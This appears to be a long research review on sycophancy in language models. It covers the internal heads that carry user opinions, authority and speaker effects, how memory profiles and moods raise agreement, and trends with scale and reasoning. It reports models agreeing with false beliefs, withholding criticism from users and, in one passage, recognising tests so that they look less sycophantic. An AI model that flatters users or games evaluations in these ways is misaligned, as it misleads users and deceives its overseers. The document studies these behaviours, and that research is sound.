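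They also ran prompts that contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, moving the correct answer from D to B, for example. These prompts change the model's answer only because the model has to look up a different letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying activity began to undo the effect of the opinion around layer 12 but didn't undo the effect of the swap until layer 17. The opinion therefore reached the place where the model writes its answer several layers before the model looked up the answer.

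A few early attention heads carried the opinion there. In Llama, replacing the output of four heads reduced agreement with the wrong opinion from 100% to 13.5% of the selected questions. In the Mistral and Gemma models, more heads carried the opinion.

#### More than copying words

These heads might only have copied the letter B from one part of the prompt to another. To test this, Chen, Ying and colleagues had the user describe the wrong answer without using any of its words. Instead of naming hydrogen, the user referred to "the lightest and most abundant element". Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same as before. A standard test for heads that copy repeated text also did not identify the original ten as such heads.

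The heads seem to carry a pointer to the answer that the prompt favors, not the answer itself. Copying a head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying the output of the later heads that look answers up. Producing this pointer takes more than copying words, since the model has to work out which option a description refers to, but it doesn't require any information about the person who gave the description.

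A comparison with Llama's base model also suggests that the mechanism doesn't need a user. For this test, the researchers replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", so the prompt didn't attribute the opinion to anyone. Seven of the ten most influential early heads were the same in the base model and the finished model. The finished model's strongest heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, while the later heads that look up answers hardly changed. Post-training had amplified an existing response to assertions. Ratings that favored agreement could have done this, but so could training the model to make better use of information in its prompt.

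The mechanism differs when the user expresses doubt without offering another answer. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", just four of the ten most influential heads were the same. Several of the others encoded the model's original correct answer and apparently helped suppress it. Disabling the heads that carry the user's opinion might therefore leave the model just as likely to back down when a user expresses doubt.

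### Whether it matters who is speaking

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that models agreed with users described as experts about as often as with those described as beginners. A model that used a picture of the user to judge claims should give more weight to the expert's opinion. The researchers gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters questions along with a user's wrong opinion, and the models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. The models' internal activity was also similar for all three kinds of user, and the researchers concluded that the models did not encode expertise.

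Grammatical person had a larger effect. Models agreed 13.6% more often on average when the opinion was in the first person ("I believe") than in the third person ("they believe").

Later studies found that expertise can matter a great deal. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed the same wrong answers on medical questions to people at four stages of a medical career. Attributing them to a first-year student had almost no effect, but attributing them to a board-certified physician cut accuracy from roughly 60% to between 15% and 34% in three models. Joswin and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described general skill levels instead of professional titles, and often matched experts with the wrong subject, such as a machine learning specialist with a biology question.

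The physician in this study was a third party, so the result shows that models respond to authority, but not that they use a picture of the user. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) varied the user's claimed expertise and found that models generally gave way more often to users who claimed to be experts. In Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B, the claim increased sycophancy overall. In GPT-5.4, it affected only how the rate of giving way rose with the model's uncertainty.

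A policy that ignored expertise could still be seeking approval, because a beginner who believes the sugar story may like agreement just as much as an expert who believes it. A policy optimized only for ratings could treat them alike, whereas one that treated opinions as evidence should trust the expert more. The larger effects of expertise therefore fit the view of Shapira and colleagues that models give too much weight to claims in the prompt. In their tests, four commercial models followed a wrong answer more often as the stated track record of its source improved. When the user and a trustworthy source suggested different wrong answers, the models followed the source more often than the user.

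The same models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. A tendency to please the user could explain this difference, but not why models follow strangers and reference books.

#### Changing the speaker without changing the text

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models use information about the speaker. The researchers gave models wrong answers attributed to either "the verified source" or a user who claimed to be an expert. Most models followed the source more often than the user. In three open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers then changed the part of the internal activity that distinguished the source from the user, without changing the text.

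Shifting a source's claim toward the user's pattern made the models less likely to follow the claim and removed 55–61% of the difference between source and user. The reverse shift, applied to a user's claim, made the models more likely to follow it. Kumar and Chopra caution that the shift may have changed more than the apparent speaker, but it had the same effect with three wordings and with the claim in different places.

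Their results also weaken the conclusion that models fail to encode expertise. The directions for sources and users had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99, yet removing one usually had a different effect from removing the other. Wang and colleagues found similarities of 0.90 to 0.997 between the levels of expertise they tested. The two studies calculated similarity differently, but a high value doesn't prove that a model treats two speakers alike.

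#### The effect of position

Some of a model's apparent responses to a person may depend on where a claim appears in the prompt. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) moved an authority's wrong claim from the start of the prompt to the end without changing the words. This increased agreement in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 percentage points.

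Yao and colleagues found a much larger difference between making a claim in the original question and making it in a reply. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, their post-trained models followed it on 12–52% of the questions they knew. When the user wrote it after the model had answered, the rate rose to 61–100%. Most of the models often gave up even their most certain answers. Position alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The models seem to respond to being contradicted, which depends on the user's role in the conversation but not on who the user is.

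### Beliefs that the user has not stated

The opinion-carrying heads could explain why a model agrees with a father who states his belief about sugar. They can't explain an answer tailored to that belief if he only asks whether to serve cake, because he hasn't stated an opinion for them to carry.

The internal evidence for this kind of tailoring is indirect. Steering can make a model treat users as poorer or more in need of comfort, and its replies change to match. But a user's social class is not one of their beliefs about the world, and the assumptions that Cheng and colleagues steered are mainly about what the user wants. The assumption closest to a belief is that the user is right, but it doesn't specify what the user is right about.

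Researchers could test this directly by changing the model's internal estimate of what the father believes while leaving his question about cake unchanged, much as Kumar and Chopra changed the apparent speaker. If the model then defended or dismissed the sugar story to match the new estimate, that estimate would be driving its agreement. They would also have to show that the model forms such an estimate when nobody intervenes, and that the estimate depends on more than a few telltale words.

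## What happens when the model is told more about the user

Personalization allows a direct test of the argument because it adds information about the user while the model and the question stay the same. Many chatbots already store details from past conversations and put them in the prompt when the user returns. If the father once mentioned that sweets make his daughter wild, a chatbot with memory could guess what he thinks about the cake.

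Sycophancy might increase in such an experiment for at least three reasons. The model may infer the user's beliefs more accurately and match them. The added text may set a personal tone that makes the model gentler with any user. The prompt's length alone may change the model's behavior. Only more accurate inference would support the claim that a better model of the rater makes a policy more sycophantic.

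### Two weeks of real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues asked 38 students at 11 US colleges to use GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks for anything they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student had a single continuous conversation with the model. The conversations averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

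The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one, the narrator goes to a hotel during a 17-hour layover and leaves behind a friend who has no visa to leave the airport. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the narrator had done something wrong.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversation, with unrelated text of the same length, and with a *memory profile*, a summary of the student in at most 20 sentences. The table gives the rate of sycophantic replies without context and the change, in percentage points, from adding each kind of context. A dagger marks changes that were not statistically significant.

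| Model | No context | Unrelated text | Real conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6† | +2.1† | +32.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9† | +2.8† |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3† |

The changes are more informative than the rates, because ChatGPT had shortened the posts and removed details, and the forum's verdicts may not apply to every rewritten story.

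Memory profiles had by far the largest effect on three of the models. A profile drawn from a conversation can't contain more about the user than the conversation does, but it may be easier for a model to use. Unlike the conversations, the profiles also came with an instruction to pick out the user's key personality traits and use them in the response. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information itself. The way a memory system condenses conversations may also matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which compares three memory systems across five models, found more sycophancy with memory than with plain chat history, and found that the memory extraction step increased it substantially.

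Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini did not give significantly more sycophantic advice to the students they understood better. The measure of understanding was how accurate the students rated each model's description of their personality. This is only weak evidence against the inference explanation, because a narrator who asks "Was I wrong?" has already made it fairly clear which answer they would like.

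### Longer prompts

The unrelated text consisted of ChatGPT-generated conversations about facts and writing tasks, and contained nothing about the student. It still made three of the five models more sycophantic. For GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the increase was about as large as with real conversations. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

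However, length does not have a consistent effect. The same kind of text made GPT-5.1 less sycophantic and hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 4 Scout's large increase is hard to interpret because the model produced gibberish with some of the long prompts, and the researchers excluded 55% of the unrelated texts. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models about 32,000 tokens of math, science and coding problems, inappropriate agreement fell by an average of 1.45 percentage points. Some of the apparent effect of length could come from the tone of the filler, since generated chats show an obliging assistant and technical problems mostly don't. Neither study tested this.

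The choice of comparison can also change the conclusion about a model. Real conversations did not significantly change GPT-5.1's rate of sycophantic replies compared with an empty prompt, but they raised it by more than 10 points compared with unrelated text of the same length. The researchers did not test whether the latter difference was significant.

### The right profile and the wrong one

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested what happens when the added information describes the wrong person. In their SycoDrift test, whose messages come from invented users, the models answered each message alone and then with various kinds of added context, including a one-paragraph profile of the user, a profile of someone as different as possible, and long conversations. On average, the rate of inappropriate agreement changed as follows:

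| Added context | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| Another person's profile | +0.35 (not significant) |
| The user's own past conversations | +1.7 |
| Another person's past conversations | +2.2 |
| Math, science and coding problems | −1.45 |

Without any context, the models agreed inappropriately in about 22% of replies. The user's own profile raised the rate for all 14 models, from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was smaller when other text came between the profile and the message. The profile added 3.87 points with the technical problems in between and 1.82 with the user's own conversations in between.

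Giving the model another person's profile made no significant difference to agreement, so the large increase required a profile that fit the user. But another person's conversations increased agreement slightly more than the user's own did, so this part of the effect does not require correct information about the user.

Agreement rose by 2.4 points even when only about 10% of the added tokens came from the user's conversations and the rest came from technical problems. If the models had been gradually learning about the user, more personal conversation should have had a larger effect. The result fits better with a cue that changes the tone of the exchange.

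Every SycoDrift message already includes the user's claim, so a profile isn't needed to identify what the user believes. It can, however, add a reason to go along with the claim. The profile result is therefore not clearly stronger evidence for inference, even though only the correct profile worked.

A language model also wrote each message around something in the user's profile that would make disagreement awkward, such as expertise in one field that the user extends to another. Suppose the father's profile describes a respected school nurse, and his message says that after 20 years of working with children he knows what sugar does to them. His own profile supports that claim to experience, while a young accountant's profile contradicts it and might make a model trust him less. The difference in results between the two profiles may therefore reflect how well each one supports the message,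 as well as how much the model knows about the user.

### Moods and other social cues

A model can also become more sycophantic after learning something that has no bearing on the user's beliefs. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. They first asked each model to comment on the actions of the narrator, presented as somebody else, and then sent the same post as the user's own message. Models that had criticized the narrator often withheld the criticism from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 27.7% of such cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 46.3%. It was much rarer for a model to criticize the user after not criticizing the narrator. Some of this difference may come from the prompts, because only the third-person version asked for a comment on the narrator's actions.

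The researchers then kept the post the same but added a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, that described the user as having recently felt sad, lonely, distressed, angry, joyful, content or optimistic. Loneliness had the largest effect, increasing the rate of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Distress increased it by 10.3 points, and joy, which had the smallest effect, by 7.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the mood. Since even joy made models less critical, sympathy for suffering users can't be the whole explanation.

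How a model learned about the user's mood could also matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior changed relatively little when the system prompt described the user as distressed. When the user had mentioned the distress in an earlier message, the model withheld criticism 16 points more often than when it had no information about mood.

With 400 posts that stated unpopular opinions, telling models that the user was in a negative mood mostly made them evasive. For opinions that GPT-4o had disagreed with in the third-person version, telling it that the user was angry raised the share of replies that took no position by 63.2 percentage points. A rater who dislikes being contradicted could still approve of an evasive reply.

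Cues in a user's message may affect sycophancy more than a profile of the user does. On average, the models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. The messages also differed in other ways, so these cues may not explain the whole difference. But a model that responds to such cues can become more agreeable without a detailed picture of the user.

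### When personal information makes a model less agreeable

Personal information can also lead a model to question the user's view of a problem. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) created 500 personas by randomly combining traits such as age, income, agreeableness and intelligence. Nine models answered prompts with and without a randomly chosen persona, and a judge model compared the two answers. If the persona made no difference, the personalized answer would win half the comparisons on any measure.

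On requests for advice, the personalized answer was more validating than the generic one in 65.8% of comparisons and more hedged in 70.0%. But it accepted the user's framing more strongly in only 26.8%, so knowing about the user usually made the models challenge the user's view of the problem more. On moral conflicts, the personalized answers were again warmer and more hedged, but they accepted the user's framing and assigned blame about as often as the generic ones. In debates, where the user strongly agreed or disagreed with a position the model had taken, the personalized answer was more open to the user's view in 70.4% of comparisons.

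Kelley and Riedl attribute these differences to the model's role. An adviser can use personal details to diagnose a problem, which may involve telling the user they are worrying about the wrong thing. A debating partner may use the same details to keep the conversation friendly. In the sugar case, a model that knows the father is an anxious person might, as his adviser, suggest that he is nervous about the party rather than the cake. If he were arguing with it about sugar, it might soften its position instead.

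The kind of question changed along with the role, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the role. The measure of openness in debates also partly measures style, because it counts hedges, questions and invitations to discuss. A model can therefore score higher without changing its position.

A longer test directly measured how often Qwen3 235B changed its position while defending it for ten rounds against an opponent played by another copy of the model. Knowing the opponent's persona did not make it give up its position significantly more often. It gave up its position more often when the opponent argued from invented personal experience, but the invented experience changed the arguments as well as what the model knew about its opponent.

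The same model became more open in the one-turn debates when told only a little about the user. A short description of Washington, D.C., about as long as a persona, made no difference. One or two sentences giving the user's age, gender, education, employment and income level made its answer more open in 74.3% of cases when the user agreed with it and 83.5% when the user disagreed. A full persona raised these figures only slightly, to 78.5% and 84.5%. Basic demographic facts are very weak evidence of what someone thinks about biofuels or any other debate topic, so it is unlikely that the model became more open because it could better infer the user's beliefs.

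Personas also had little effect on factual questions. When a user said they strongly believed a wrong answer to a law or philosophy question, the models' accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on average, with or without a persona. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement on factual claims by 5.15 points, while a mismatched profile had no significant effect overall. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a random persona has no particular connection to the claim and so is more like the mismatched profile.

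### Mirroring views that the user has not stated

The political part of Jain and colleagues' study is the most direct test of the argument, because the students did not state their views in the question. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained possible US government policies on topics such as immigration, taxes and abortion, with and without the student's conversation in the prompt. The students then rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation reflected their own political views.

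The models also guessed each student's politics from the conversation. The students scored these guesses from −2 (very inaccurate) to 2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. GPT-4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude's for 45%.

The researchers used a regression to estimate how the conversation affected the ratings. Leaving out the terms for gender and political views, the estimated effect is

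change in rating = β₁ + β₂ × accuracy of the guess

β₁ is the effect of adding the conversation when the model makes no guess, and β₂ is the further effect of each step in accuracy. For Claude, β₁ was 0.18 and β₂ was 0.20. For GPT-4.1 Mini, β₁ was −0.04 and β₂ was 0.12. Only the β₂ values were significantly different from zero. Compared with no guess, a very accurate guess was therefore associated with explanations about 0.4 points closer to the student's views for Claude and 0.25 points closer for GPT-4.1 Mini.

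The fourth premise predicts this pattern. Having a student's conversation was not enough to make a model mirror the student's politics, but the more accurately the model could infer those politics, the more it mirrored them.

The result is only a correlation in a small group of students and with two models. The researchers did not control how accurate the guesses were. Students whose politics were easy to guess may have discussed politics more or held more typical views.

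Students with typical views could produce this pattern without any mirroring by the model. One sample guess, based on a conversation about data analysis and health, described a pragmatic centrist who values evidence. A student with those views might rate the guess as accurate and also find the model's usual explanations agreeable, even without her conversation in the prompt. The regression has no separate term for how such students rated explanations written without their conversations, so its estimate of the effect of inference could include some of this existing agreement.

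Even if the mirroring was real, it might not be sycophancy, because the question allowed many reasonable answers. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that deciding when such mirroring becomes excessive is a value judgment. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) accounts for useful personalization by also testing whether models use valid memories when they should.

A similar test on personal advice gave mixed results. The students rated how closely each reply matched the advice they would give a friend. For Claude, the rating rose by 0.18 points with each step in how accurately the model had described the student's personality. For GPT-4.1 Mini, accuracy made no difference.

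There is also some evidence that models respond to how much a user wants agreement. In Kelley and Riedl's debates, personas that a judge model rated as preferring validation were more likely to get a more open answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker pattern. When models saw only the message, they were slightly less likely to agree inappropriately with users whose profiles suggested a wish for agreement. Adding the profiles increased inappropriate agreement slightly more for these users than for others, which brought the two groups level. The researchers treat this as only an association, because the same profile descriptions had shaped the messages.

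*PersistBench* (2026) comes closer to the father's situation on matters of fact. Each test case stores a strong and clearly false belief in the model's memory, then asks an open-ended question that doesn't mention it. Models usually reinforced the belief. This shows that a model can use a stored belief without being prompted, but not that it can infer one, because the belief is written out in memory. To test inference, a researcher could ask the same question about cake after randomly assigning profiles that hint that the user believes the sugar story, hint that the user doubts it, or give no hint. If models that read the hints more accurately also shifted their answers further toward the hinted belief, inference would be the likely cause.

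All of these experiments changed what a model was told about users after its training was over, so they do not show what it would learn if developers put users' profiles in its prompts during training and rewarded it with those users' ratings. The profiles would then help it predict which answer each user would rate highly. Even a model like Claude 4.6 Opus, whose agreement hardly changed when it saw a profile, might learn to depend on them. If users rated corrections highly, it might learn to use their profiles to make its corrections more convincing.

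## Whether larger and more capable models are more sycophantic

Larger models are usually better than smaller ones at inferring what people think and want, so if a better model of the rater makes a policy more sycophantic, sycophancy should grow with size. Early studies found that it did, at least on questions of opinion. Later studies, most of which used other tests, have mostly found no trend or the opposite trend.

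### Early results on opinions

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on questions from users who had described themselves and their views. Larger models sided with the user more often. The effect appeared even in base models, which had no RLHF training, and RLHF made little difference to it. The researchers thought this worrying but perhaps expected, because internet text contains many conversations between people who share views.

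Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ran the same tests on PaLM, a family of Google models. How often the models matched the user's opinion rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion one, and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Fine-tuning on instructions also raised this rate, by an average of 26.0% for the smallest model. When the researchers deleted the users' opinions from the prompts, the models did not favor the answers that would have matched those opinions.

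Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason for size to have this effect, but they suggest in a footnote that larger models may be better at working out which answer choice fits the user's opinion. *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, quotes a sample prompt that requires this skill. In it, Alice, a language researcher, says she disagrees that most recent work on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the model agrees or disagrees with that claim. To match her view, the model has to infer that it corresponds to "Disagree". A model that can't make this inference will match her about half the time by chance, however strongly its training favors agreement.

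If the footnote is right, the PaLM results are a simple case of the fourth premise. Models of every size could have had the same tendency to agree, but only the larger ones could act on it. This remains a guess, because Wei and colleagues did not measure how well each model identified the choice that matched the user's view.

They also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. With no opinion in the prompt, all the instruction-tuned PaLM models except the smallest rejected the sums close to 100% of the time. When the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and endorsed the sum, models of every size tended to accept it, even those that had rejected such sums before. However, ChatGPT and Bard, the commercial chatbots of the time, showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests. The researchers thought this might be due to additional training data or hidden instructions in the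 prompt.

### The dispute over base models

nostalgebraist found the result for base models strange. Nothing in Alice's prompt indicates that the assistant shares her opinions, so a model that only predicts text shouldn't be able to predict the assistant's answer confidently.

In 2023, nostalgebraist tested OpenAI's models on the same questions about language research. The base model davinci gave the answer that matched the user's view an average probability of 53.7%, and a newer base model, davinci-002, gave it 53.5%, where 50% is chance. Agreement did not rise with model size. The fine-tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic, but an earlier one, text-davinci-001, was much less so.

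Perez suggested that scoring might explain the disagreement, because the Anthropic study counted how often the matching answer was more likely instead of averaging its probability. Using Anthropic's method hardly changed the OpenAI results. Another reader noticed that the original prompts ended with "I believe the best answer is". Adding those words moved davinci to 56.7% and davinci-002 to 52.6%. Perez denied a third possible explanation, that Anthropic's supposed base models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant.

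The most likely remaining explanation is the training text. A base model will predict agreement if exchanges that resemble the prompt usually end in agreement, and how often they do may vary between companies' training text. Later research has not settled the question, and Yao and colleagues attribute the conflicting results partly to differences in what the tests measure.

A reader with access to GPT-4's base model reported that it agreed with users on 56.7% of 1,000 questions, only slightly more often than chance. Yet GPT-4 could almost certainly tell what users thought. Being able to tell what a user thinks is therefore not enough to make a model agree. Training also has to favor using that information, as the third premise requires.

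### Holding a position under pressure

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, found that larger models gave way less. Their test, SYCON Bench, has 500 conversations of five turns each, in three scenarios. In debates, the model defends an assigned position against a user who keeps disagreeing. In the other two, the user's question assumes either an offensive stereotype or a false fact, and the model should object and keep objecting. The score is the average number of turns the model lasts before it fails, so higher is better:

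| Model | Debate | Stereotypes | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.65 | 1.14 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.90 | 1.32 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.85 | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (trained to reason) | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| o3-mini (trained to reason) | 4.97 | 2.31 | 2.98 |

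The larger model lasted longer in every scenario, and so did the model trained to reason. But the biggest gains came in the debates, which were the weakest test of sycophancy. The researchers had told the model to maintain its position, and the user kept disagreeing without offering arguments. Reasonable people differ on the topics debated, so a model that held out was mainly following its instructions. A model that better understood what the person running the debate wanted would also hold out longer.

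The gains on false facts partly reflect greater knowledge. Hong and colleagues asked models directly whether the false assumptions they had failed to challenge were true. The models correctly rejected 51–75% of them, so they had accepted those assumptions despite being able to identify them as false. In the remaining cases, they apparently lacked the relevant knowledge. Teaching a model more facts would therefore raise its score even if it deferred to users as much as before.

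Size also changed the effect of fine-tuning. In the debates, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B kept its position after the first objection 71% of the time, and the fine-tuned version 15%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 94% and 45%. At 70 billion parameters and above, both fine-tuned models kept their position at least 99% of the time. Fine-tuning seems to have made the small models compliant but not the large ones, though the researchers had to prompt the base models differently to make them converse.

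Other tests of pushback are less favorable to larger models. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), an earlier study of the Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen families, found that larger models were more accurate before the user challenged them, but not reliably less sycophantic. Sycophancy did not decrease with size among the Llama-2 models, and it increased with size among the Qwen models.

A model's overall rate of giving way can also combine different kinds of failure. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates failures caused by a lack of competence from what it calls true sycophancy. The Llama model's failures came mainly from a lack of competence, the Qwen model's mainly from true sycophancy, and a GPT model's from both. The Llama and Qwen models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of scale.

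### The newest models

The broadest recent survey found no trend. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) sent 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each message described a decision, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and said which way the user was leaning. A judge model then counted the considerations each reply gave for and against that leaning.

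Every model gave more considerations in favor than against. The first few models released were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the share of supporting considerations has fallen by only 0.24 percentage points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could have missed a small trend, because they had to switch to a newer judge for models added after April 2026. They also scored a reply as evenly balanced when the judge found no considerations in it, which happened in about 27% of cases.

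The same study suggests why sycophancy might level off. In an experiment with 1,510 people in the United States, some conversations used a chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT and others used a version instructed to make participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of considerations supporting that leaning was 62% for the ordinary chatbot and 77% for the more sycophantic one. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. They preferred GPT-5.2, the newer of the two underlying models, to GPT-4o.

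These differences are small, and they don't show that people dislike sycophancy as such. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people rated affirming advice well above disapproving advice. Both results could hold if people like some agreement but not too much. A policy with a perfect model of such raters would agree only as much as they like best. Once a policy reached that level, improving its model of them would not make it more sycophantic on average.

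A flat average may also hide opposite trends in different behaviors. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to repeat the experiments behind 50 published findings. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of that period. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged. But the tendency to adjust praise to the user's preferences had become stronger than in the original study.

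One would expect that contrast if knowledge mainly reduces sycophancy about facts. But this is only a comparison of two findings, and an effect that has disappeared on average can still be strong in particular models. Newer models also differ from older ones in much more than size.

Companies' own tests show improvement too. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though it gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Differences between companies remain large, and capability alone does not easily explain the wide range of Pander Scores that Botas and colleagues found among flagship models.

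A capable model may recognize that it is being tested, which makes the test less reliable. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The company has seen only modest effects on behavior so far. But a sycophancy test is a kind of grader that rewards disagreement, so a policy that recognized the test and behaved accordingly would look less sycophantic because it had a better model of its grader.

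### What reasoning changes

The reasoning models in SYCON Bench also failed differently from ordinary chat models. Chat models tended to accept the user's assumption at once, while reasoning models more often gave structured arguments and background before agreeing with the user. Reasoning models also sometimes missed the point. When a user asked whether anybody even lives in Crimea, one gave an elaborate geopolitical explanation instead of correcting the assumption.

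Those comparisons are between models whose training also differed in other ways. A cleaner test varies how much the same model reasons before it answers. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did this with three models, using the lowest and highest reasoning settings available. The share of supporting considerations changed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction.

Models can also use reasoning to please people. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses a psychological model of politeness to estimate how much a language model's replies favor being informative, being kind, or only appearing kind. When told to put a person's good mood ahead of useful feedback, all the model families shifted toward a pattern that the researchers associate with sycophancy, with a lot of weight on appearing kind and little on informing people. The shift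 was sharpest between no reasoning and a small amount of it. Instructions to be informative, or both informative and kind, did not have as pronounced an effect.

### Why size cannot settle the question

A larger model may read its users better and know more facts, and it has often had different training. Each of these can change its rate of sycophancy. Suppose three models are equally inclined to defer. Each goes along with a user's false belief whenever it recognizes the belief and does not know the truth firmly enough to hold on to it. If *q* is the chance of recognizing the belief and *k* is the chance of knowing the truth firmly, and the two are independent, then the model goes along in

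*q* × (1 − *k*)

of cases. On a pure matter of opinion, there is no fact to hold on to, so *k* is zero and the rate is simply *q*. When the user states the belief plainly, *q* is 1. Some invented figures show what happens as models grow:

| | Recognizes an unstated belief (*q*) | Knows the fact firmly (*k*) | Goes along on facts, belief unstated | Goes along on facts, belief stated | Goes along on opinions, belief unstated |
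|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Medium model | 80% | 60% | 32% | 40% | 80% |
| Large model | 95% | 90% | 9.5% | 10% | 95% |

The inclination to defer is the same in all three models, but how sycophancy appears to change with size depends on the test. It appears to grow when researchers test opinions, shrink when they state false beliefs outright, and rise slightly and then fall when they only hint at those beliefs.

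Training can reverse any of these trends. If the large model's developer had trained it to defer half as often, it would go along with 47.5% of unstated opinions, less than the small model does, even though it infers those opinions much more accurately.

The evidence roughly fits this pattern. Opinion matching rose with size in the PaLM models, while larger models resisted false claims better in SYCON Bench. But real models don't fit it exactly. The PaLM models endorsed sums they could identify as false, so even a firmly learned fact does not guarantee that a model will rely on it. Training can also give a model a settled position, or a habit of staying neutral, on questions that have no correct answer.

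The incentive to defer can also change with capability, because echoing a rater increases reward only above a certain accuracy, and more knowledge raises that threshold. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and note that sycophancy varies with task design, preference data and training setup. They describe the relationship between capability scores and safety as under-characterized.

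### Measuring inference directly

A model's size is only a rough proxy for how well it can model the rater. *Theory-of-mind* tests measure that ability more directly by checking whether a model can work out what somebody believes, often in a story where the belief is false. No study appears to have given the same models both a theory-of-mind test and a sycophancy test.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* comes closest to addressing this question. It found that models increased their mirroring of users' views only when they could infer those views accurately. But this finding compares users, and the pattern need not hold across models. A model that is generally better at inferring what people think might still mirror them less if its training encouraged mirroring less.

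A strong correlation across models between sycophancy and the ability to infer beliefs would be hard to interpret, because models that are better at inferring beliefs usually also know more, and companies seldom publish the rewards they use. An experiment would have to change the ability to infer beliefs while keeping knowledge and reward the same.

A researcher could start with two copies of one model. The first would learn to predict people's unstated beliefs from things they had written. The second would train on the same texts for as long, but on a task unrelated to beliefs, such as identifying the topic. If the copies then differed at inferring beliefs but scored the same on factual tests, the researcher would train both further with the same prompts and the same reward. The result of interest is

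(change in sycophancy of the first copy) − (change in sycophancy of the second copy)

with each change measured from just before to just after the training on rewards.

If the main argument is right and the reward favors agreement, the first copy should be more sycophantic than the second on questions where users only hint at a false belief, as when the father asks about cake without mentioning sugar. Where users state the belief, both copies can read it, so the difference should be close to zero. A second run with a reward that favors correction would check this. If the first copy still became more sycophantic than the second, the reward for agreement could not be the explanation.

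## Training on feedback from raters the policy can read

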